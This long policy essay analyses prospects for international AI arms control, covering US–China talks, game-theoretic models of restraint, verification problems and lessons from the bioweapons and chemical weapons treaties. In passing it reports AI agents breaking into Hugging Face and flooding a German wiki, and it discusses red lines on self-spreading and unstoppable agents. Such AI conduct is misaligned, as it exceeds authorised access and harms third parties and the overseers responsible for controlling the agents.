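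The restraint weakened when a major war made mines useful again. Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The stigma against mines most affected states outside the treaty when they had little need for mines, and it didn't stop some members from leaving once a neighbour had used them.

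Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the landmine process or go to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and five days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The 163 votes of October 2026 would be more than enough to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way, if those governments also voted for binding rules.

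A treaty made this way would have less influence on outsiders than the landmine ban had, because autonomous drones are improving quickly and every large army is buying them, while mines were an old weapon of declining value to the richest armies. A coalition treaty could still affect exports and complicate joint operations between its members and the United States. The method would work much worse for frontier AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the computing power it was meant to control.

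### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, officials discussed guardrails for AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue about AI (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

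Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This setting makes it easy for either government to link AI safety to tariffs or chips. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's new name for ordinary AI.

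Bessent outlined the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at the September meeting Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government also can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took more than a week to connect its models to the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials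 would have had nothing to report to Beijing during those days. The channel will be much more useful if both countries also make their developers report incidents quickly.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both statements appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

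Under the broader version, a human must be involved in every military decision that AI makes, including the choice of targets. If Trump accepted that version, he accepted something close to the rule that his diplomats removed in September. Under the narrower version, an officer could order an offensive and then let autonomous weapons choose thousands of targets. American conduct in Geneva that same week fits the narrower version.

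China's account doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI on the same day. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear launch, but only one government has described it, whereas both affirmed the 2024 statement. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

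The two governments have clearly agreed only to exchange information, which even some people who distrust China support. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that Washington would learn more about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities through safety talks. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can benefit from cooperation without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Semafor also found sceptics who thought a dialogue could backfire. A red line would require much more of both governments than talks do, because each would have to give something up.

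### When restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. A simple game shows when that holds. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not Martin and Kelly's.

Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3 and a race between the two at 1. Racing while the other holds back is worth 4, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. These values create a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, 1 instead of 0 if it races), so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3.

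Now suppose that if either country races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 10 points. This lowers each country's expected payoff by 2 points in every outcome where at least one of them races. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| United States races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

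If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing, with a payoff of −1 instead of −2. Either mutual restraint or a mutual race is therefore stable once both sides expect it. In this example, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do so.

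With these values, restraint is the better choice for a government when the chance that its rival also holds back, multiplied by the chance of disaster, is more than 10%. If the chance of disaster is 40%, the government only needs to be more than 25% confident that its rival will hold back. If the chance of disaster is below 10%, it should race even if it is certain that its rival won't.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust between them. Independent audits of frontier development, which Martin and Kelly consider feasible, would raise each side's confidence.

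But audits wouldn't sway a government that thinks a disaster is unlikely. Bessent said in May that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance", and Trump warned in September against killing "the golden goose". If they believe the chance of disaster is 5%, then with these payoffs even perfect inspections wouldn't persuade them to stop. The case for mutual restraint therefore depends first on how likely disaster is, which governments disagree about, and only then on game theory.

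The table also assumes that both countries value restraint equally. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, objects that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If mutual restraint froze the American lead, it might be worth only 1 to China, which could get 2 by racing alone. China would then race even if it were sure of American restraint. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. In the example, the threat works if it reduces the value of racing to China by more than 1. The United States could also make restraint worth more than 2 to China, perhaps by selling it better chips, though American policy is moving in the opposite direction.

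### Should the United States widen its lead first?

Opponents of an early deal can point to the history of arms control. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only it had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused because the plan would have kept it behind. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. On this view, rivals sign strategic arms treaties only when they are equals, so China will reject limits while it is behind, and the United States would be foolish to offer them while it is ahead. Opponents can therefore argue that the United States should widen its lead now and negotiate later from a stronger position.

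American policy already looks something like this. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent has said that the American lead is the reason Beijing wants to discuss guardrails.

A long lead could also help with safety. A country that is a year ahead can pause for six months to fix a dangerous model and still be ahead, while a country with a one-month lead can't. But this only helps if the leading country will use the time for safety, and a president who dislikes guardrails because they might lose him the lead probably won't use it that way.

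The history doesn't really support widening the lead. If treaties need equals, a bigger gap makes a treaty less likely. But unequal powers have also signed treaties. In 1963 the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet both accepted a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Parity mattered more in 1972 because the agreement limited each side's missile launchers, and such limits preserve a ranking between the two sides. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, resented it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

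The argument from parity is therefore strong against a cap on training, which would hold China behind the United States or force the United States to wait, but much weaker against a ban on a practice such as releasing self-spreading programs. That ban wouldn't determine which country has the best model, so the two could agree to it even while one is far ahead.

### Lewis's case against an agreement on bioweapons

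James Lewis, a technology policy analyst, thinks that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), published on 31 August, he sets three conditions for any agreement on AI. The parties must see the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must agree that it needs to be dealt with. There must also be few parties, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He would keep the talks out of the United Nations and wouldn't let technology executives take part as equals with states.

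Lewis found the first two conditions missing. China had expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seemed to believe it could manage the risk without a pause, and neither China nor Russia appeared willing to discuss the danger seriously. He also warned that China might negotiate to slow the United States down. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

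Biological weapons are also hard to restrict because the same equipment can brew beer or grow a pathogen. Past negotiators considered restricting breweries. Inspectors can't check much from a distance. Lewis cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples had seemed to show a weapons plant. The American claim concerned an ingredient of nerve gas, not a biological weapon, but the case still shows that remote evidence can mislead. He also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this.

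His history of their use is too reassuring. He mentions only attacks on a salad bar and a subway car, but Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. More importantly, the danger of infecting one's own side deters governments far more than it deters a small group that wants mass death or doesn't expect to survive. AI might also reduce the practical difficulties that have defeated such groups, by helping them solve problems that used to require an expert.

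The best answer to Lewis is that a useful agreement could be much smaller than the one he attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, so the United States and China wouldn't need to negotiate about each other's military laboratories. Each could promise to test its own companies' models and to keep dangerous help away from terrorists and criminals. Neither government gains when a terrorist gets that help, so neither has much reason to cheat. Non-state actors were the stated subject of the talks in May, and a deal between two governments also meets Lewis's condition about the number of parties.

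His claim that China was unwilling to talk was also soon out of date, since Beijing agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel less than four weeks after he published it. But neither government has accepted a limit by agreeing to talk, and his warning about one-sided thresholds applies even to the smaller agreement. A model can't be kept from terrorists once its weights are public, so the agreement would have to restrict open release. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. Beijing could reasonably suspect that this time the Americans had chosen a threshold that covered Chinese products and not their own.

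## The case for defining prohibitions before verification exists

Inspectors can't yet verify most of the red lines that campaigners want, and some of the missing tools are years away. Governments therefore have to choose between agreeing on prohibitions now and waiting until somebody could catch a cheat. The case for agreeing first can be set out in five steps:

1. Engineers can't design verification tools until they know what the tools must detect.
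2. An agreed prohibition changes what people do even when nobody verifies it.
3. Building the tools takes years, and meanwhile companies and armies come to rely on the practices a treaty would forbid.
4. States agree more easily on a prohibition before anyone depends on the practice.
5. States should therefore define the prohibitions first.

Most advocates make only part of this argument. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, come closest to making all of it. They want states, laboratories and weapons experts to agree on restraint before a technology arrives already militarised or hard to restrict. The online essay *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that governments can start negotiating, and even sign, before settling the detailed rules, because many treaties have procedures for updating their rules. But the essay also treats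 whether verification is feasible as a critical question, and relies on experts who think it is.

The Global Call also puts definitions first. At its launch, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie said that nations must at least agree on limits, while his colleague Niki Iliadis said an independent institution "with teeth" would eventually be needed, according to The Verge Today. Under the plan on its website, scientists and diplomats would define the red lines, governments would then open negotiations, and the resulting treaty would include verification and an independent oversight body. So the campaign wants early agreement on wording, but it doesn't ask states to accept a binding ban without verification. The five steps support early agreement on wording much better than they support such a ban.

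### What engineers need to know before they start

Engineers need to know what a treaty prohibits before they can design tools to verify compliance. A meter on a data centre's power supply, for example, can help to reveal a training run, but it can't detect whether an agent has copied itself. In Beijing, the IDAIS scientists first named five red lines, then called for methods to "operationalize" them before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.

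Engineers need a definition of a prohibited act before they can build tools to detect it, but they don't need a signed ban. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built on its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. But the experts always knew what they had to detect, because an underground nuclear explosion is a well-defined event. "Unauthorised self-improvement" is less clear, since an engineer would first have to know whether it includes a model that adjusts its own instructions overnight. Even without a definition, engineers can start on tools that serve several red lines, such as chip registries and tamper-proof logs.

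They also need to know how much undetected cheating governments will tolerate. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

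A clause on AI training would face the same problem. "Detect large undeclared runs" is too vague to be a specification; it needs numbers, such as "detect nine in ten runs above the limit within 30 days." Only governments can choose those numbers, and opponents of a treaty can always ask for stricter ones. In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. If governments agree early on an acceptable level of doubt, opponents will find it harder to raise the standard each time engineers meet it.

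### Whether an unverified ban changes anything

Even without inspectors, employees can refuse to violate a prohibition, lawyers can warn against violating it, and journalists can investigate violations. For example, Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and early in 2026 the company refused to drop those limits. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their own companies to uphold the same limits. The Global Call's website cites this as a sign of momentum. It is decent evidence that a stated limit can hold when keeping it costs money, but Anthropic chose the limit itself, while a treaty also has to restrain those who don't want one.

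Sceptics reply that an unverified ban restrains only honest parties. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm Beijing's compliance, or whether Beijing would pause while American companies held a lead. This objection is very strong for a freeze on frontier development, because the honest side could lose a race it cares about more than almost anything else.

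The objection to unverified bans is much weaker for a ban on helping terrorists with biological weapons. A government that keeps that promise while its rival breaks it loses almost nothing. An unverified ban can therefore work where cheating brings little advantage, but advocates are wrong to apply this argument to every red line.

### Years of talking and years of building

Shaw and colleagues argue that restraint becomes harder once developers release a capability, military planners adopt it in nuclear systems, or laboratories build it into biological work. Lawyers have long made the same point about autonomous weapons. *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*, a chapter from Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, warned that technology would outpace diplomacy unless states moved from abstract talk to negotiation. By then, governments had held eight in-depth meetings.

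The same talks are also evidence against defining prohibitions first, because definitions take years too, and engineers who had waited for them would still not have started work on verification. After twelve years, the talks have produced no ban, and SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* found continuing debate about which types and uses to prohibit.

Suppose a definition takes four years to agree on and the verification tools take five to build. Doing one after the other would take nine years. If three of the five years go on general tools that engineers can start building at once, only two years of work remain after the definition is ready, and the total falls to six. Entrenchment is a good reason to start both early, but it doesn't justify making either group wait for the other.

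### Agreeing before anyone depends on the practice

The ban on blinding lasers is a good argument for acting early. Governments adopted it in 1995, when a Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale but before armies relied on them. The ban has no verification system, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since. The weapons' low military value may explain this as much as the ban's timing does, because armies had plenty of other ways to disable soldiers.

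Uncertainty about who will win the AI race can also make a deal easier to reach. Daley thinks the United States and China are most likely to accept limited monitoring while neither can be sure that a lead in AI would last. Once one of them was sure of keeping its lead, it would have little reason to warn the other of anything.

However, states can come to depend on a technology's expected capabilities long before it has them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to make states much more powerful, which is why the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in it. The time when states could easily have agreed on prohibitions for frontier AI in general has probably passed. It may still be easy to agree to prohibit practices that few governments want, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch.

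Early definitions can also miss the form a technology later takes. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders, and Germany could argue that it had fired no projectiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this weakness by defining chemical weapons by their purpose. A treaty on AI would similarly need to describe the forbidden result and leave technical details to an annex that experts can update.

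### Building the tools first

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories believe that companies may soon automate AI research and that the world may need to gain time, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

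The blogger thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatories. A tally that evening put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, but senior people were heavily represented, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

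Companies have a reason to want such tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among developers that progress may need to slow, though no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once, with a way to confirm that a slowdown is happening. One OpenAI signatory mentioned competition law as another obstacle, since rivals that agree to slow down together may look like a cartel.

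Putting the tools first made the statement easy to sign. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is, or whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, can agree that governments should have the option. But it also made the statement vague. "Pace" could mean a cap on chips, a delay between models or a limit on how much research AI does, and each needs different tools. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, accused the statement of "softpedaling" and doubted that security measures or oversight would help once AI systems were improving themselves. Thezvi thought a blunter text would have lost important signatures, which is probably true, but engineers still can't tell from the statement which tools to build.

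Others want to start with government capacity or with action by the companies. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends introducing reporting rules, whistleblower protections and secure channels between governments as soon as possible. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers called on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They thought AI was moving faster than governments could act, but did not see the framework as a replacement for law.

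### Ban and verification together

MIRI wants the prohibition and the means of checking it to take effect together. In a talk on its draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher says that neither side should have to take the other at its word. In MIRI's view, one successful cheat could destroy everyone, so a ban that most states obey most of the time isn't good enough. With ten capable parties, each with a 2% chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one cheats that year is about 18%. Arete News reported that Volker Türk also paired red lines with verification in his appeal to the Human Rights Council, though he was not proposing a halt.

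A package delays every step until its hardest part is ready. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy put international control first and the surrender of American bombs second. The Soviet Union proposed banning bombs and destroying existing ones first, and adding detailed controls later. Both governments said they wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, but they got neither the ban nor the controls. This is evidence against the claim that a shared goal leads to a strong treaty. It also shows why states fight over the order of steps, since an unverified ban would have favored the Soviet Union, which had no bombs to give up and was much better at keeping secrets.

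### Proceeding in stages

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts in a footnote that states might prefer smaller steps that keep their options open. The footnote also mentions that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. Setting the prohibition first and the inspection details later worked fairly well, but not perfectly. Iraq had joined the treaty and was regularly inspected, but it still ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 1991. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model protocol that gives inspectors much wider access in states that accept it. Because the treaty already prohibited Iraq's programme, nobody had to argue about whether Iraq had done wrong, and the only question was how to detect future violations.

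Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a framework convention with a wide scope and specific obligations on issues where states already converge, so that states can adopt binding rules on those issues without waiting for a later protocol. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) suggests working on red lines and incident monitoring at the same time, since records of real incidents can show where a definition is too narrow. For example, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages, and few people drafting a ban on "unauthorised access" in 2025 would have thought of wikis.

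The danger of going in stages is that governments stop after the first one. Biological weapons are the clearest example.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, partly because armies thought biological weapons were less useful and might therefore accept a ban on them without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union then had a veto.

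The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

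This is strong evidence that an unverified ban won't stop a determined state, but weaker evidence that negotiators were wrong to agree on the ban before verification. The Soviet Union was very unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories in 1972, so the realistic alternative was probably no ban. But the lack of inspections may have made things worse, because honest parties couldn't prove they were complying. Former Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

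Negotiators began trying to add verification in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, and the talks collapsed. Daley also mentions disputes over export controls, but thinks the technology made all these disputes harder to resolve. A building that houses a dual-use fermenter may also hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons.

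By then the convention had been in force for 26 years, and the biotechnology industry had grown enormously and had much more to hide from inspectors. Entrenchment can therefore prevent states from adding verification later, though supporters of defining prohibitions first cite it as a reason for an early ban. Shaw and colleagues expect the verification gap to matter more as AI spreads through synthetic biology, because dangerous capabilities could emerge before anyone can say with confidence that a weapons programme exists.

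### Chemical weapons: seventy years from ban to inspection

States agreed that using chemical weapons was wrong nearly 70 years before they agreed how to check that nobody had them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war, without verification. Italy still used gas in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iran and its own Kurdish population. European armies didn't use it on the battlefields of the Second World War, mainly because they feared retaliation. The biological convention committed its parties to continue negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 established a complete ban with inspections.

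Work on defining the Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibitions overlapped with work on the tools for verifying them. During the negotiations, several governments held trial inspections at chemical plants on their own territory, which showed diplomats what inspectors could find and what companies wanted to protect. After the signing in January 1993, a preparatory commission spent four years setting up the inspectorate before the obligations took effect in April 1997. By July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

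Factors other than inspection help explain that success. The Cold War was over, and the two largest owners had little use for their ageing weapons. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention. But inspectors oversaw only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. Attackers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in England in 2018 and against the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Parties may demand a short-notice inspection of a state they suspect, but none has done so. The system was much better at destroying weapons that states were ready to give up than at exposing those they wanted to keep.

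Chemical weapons were also easier to inspect than biological ones and were negotiated at a better time politically, so comparing the two treaties can't show how much the order of steps mattered. *AI and Arms Control*, which examines attempts at arms control from ancient times to the present, likewise proposes that several factors influence success.

### When cheating pays

A simple model can separate the bans that need verification from those that don't. A party complies when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a treaty has no inspectors, but informants, spies and victims still give a 0.2 chance of detection, and a party that is caught loses 10. The expected loss is 2, which is enough to deter a party that would gain 1 by cheating but not one that would gain 5. Deterring the second party would require either raising the chance of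 detection above 0.5 or raising the loss above 25.

In the model, a definition can also change conduct by itself. Suppose that before any agreement, governments dispute whether a practice is wrong, so a state exposed for it would lose only 4. The expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1, so the state goes ahead. A clear prohibition that raises the loss to 10 raises the expected loss to 2 and deters the state, even though the chance of detection is the same.

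The Soviet programme ran for about 16 years between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. If the chance of decisive exposure had been 20% each year, the programme would have had only a 3% chance of lasting that long. The real annual chance of exposure was probably far lower. The likely penalty for exposure was also small, since in 1980 the United States publicly raised its suspicions about the anthrax outbreak and the Soviet Union suffered no serious consequences. Inspectors would have made detection more likely, but the parties also needed a way round the Soviet veto.

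The timing of detection also matters. The basic rule assumes that a cheat keeps its gain even if caught. If inspectors can stop a forbidden project before it produces that gain, a cheat that is caught loses the gain too. With a 0.5 chance of detection and a loss of 10, the ban then deters cheating for any gain below 10, instead of below 5. Daley likewise writes that a regime that discovers a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

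More verification can deter even honest states from signing, because it exposes their secrets. Data that show whether a training run stayed below a limit may also show how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Suppose a ban is worth 4 to a state, but the inspections needed to enforce it would reveal secrets worth 5. The state won't sign, even if it intends to comply. Daley describes a possible cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain and demands more, and better AI analysis makes all the data more revealing. He proposes letting the inspected party check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, though he admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

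### Which red lines could come first

The table applies the model to eight red lines, with a loss of 10 for each. The other numbers are rough, illustrative guesses about a government that wants to cheat or let its companies cheat.

| Red line | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection without new tools | Expected loss | Can it come before verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing self-spreading programs | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | Yes |
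| Publicly releasing models that help make chemical or biological weapons | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | Yes |
| Running agents that their operator can't stop | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 | Yes, with a duty to report escapes |
| Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Yes, while the gain stays tiny |
| Letting weapons attack targets that no human has checked | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | No |
| Secretly developing autonomous cyberweapons | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | No |
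| Automating AI research without human approval | 8 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| Secretly training models above an agreed limit | 8 | 0.5 | 5 | No |

The first four answers would stay the same if each gain were 50% larger, but for different reasons. A public release is visible, and anyone can test the model afterwards, so a government that allowed a forbidden one would struggle to hide it. An agent that breaks into other people's computers leaves victims who may report it. Almost nothing would reveal that a state had automated its nuclear launch decisions, so that ban holds only because few leaders want to hand the decision over. A government that came to fear a surprise attack on its leadership might put its gain from automation at 1 instead of 0.1, and the ban would then fail. This ban doesn't strictly meet the Global Call's demand for "clear and verifiable" red lines, but states would give up so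 little by agreeing to it that there is no point in waiting.

The model also assumes that a state caught breaking a ban loses a lot. If a powerful state stood to lose only 2 instead of 10 when caught, the ban on self-spreading programs would fail as well, because the expected loss from breaking it would be 0.6 and the gain would be 1. Agreed penalties therefore matter even for the red lines that can be defined before verification exists.

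A limit on training requires the strongest verification. With a gain of 8 and a loss of 10, inspectors would need better than an 80% chance of catching a forbidden run, or a good chance of stopping it early. A state that accepted such a limit without inspectors would be relying on its rival to pass up a large advantage. Daley suggests starting with a smaller bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, without capping anything. A state would usually gain less by failing to declare a run than by breaking a cap, and the monitors would learn what their tools can and can't detect.

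Waiting for verification makes much less sense for secret cyberweapons, because a robust way to check for them may never exist. States would do better to settle for the ban on releasing self-spreading programs.

For a cap on training, negotiators could allow a preparation period like the four years the chemical weapons inspectorate had. States would agree now on the definition, the penalties and how much undetected cheating they could accept, but the cap would not bind anyone until joint tests showed that the verification tools met that standard. The treaty should also set a date for the parties to meet again if the tools fail. Otherwise, a government that never wanted the cap could delay it indefinitely by continuing to find faults in the tools.
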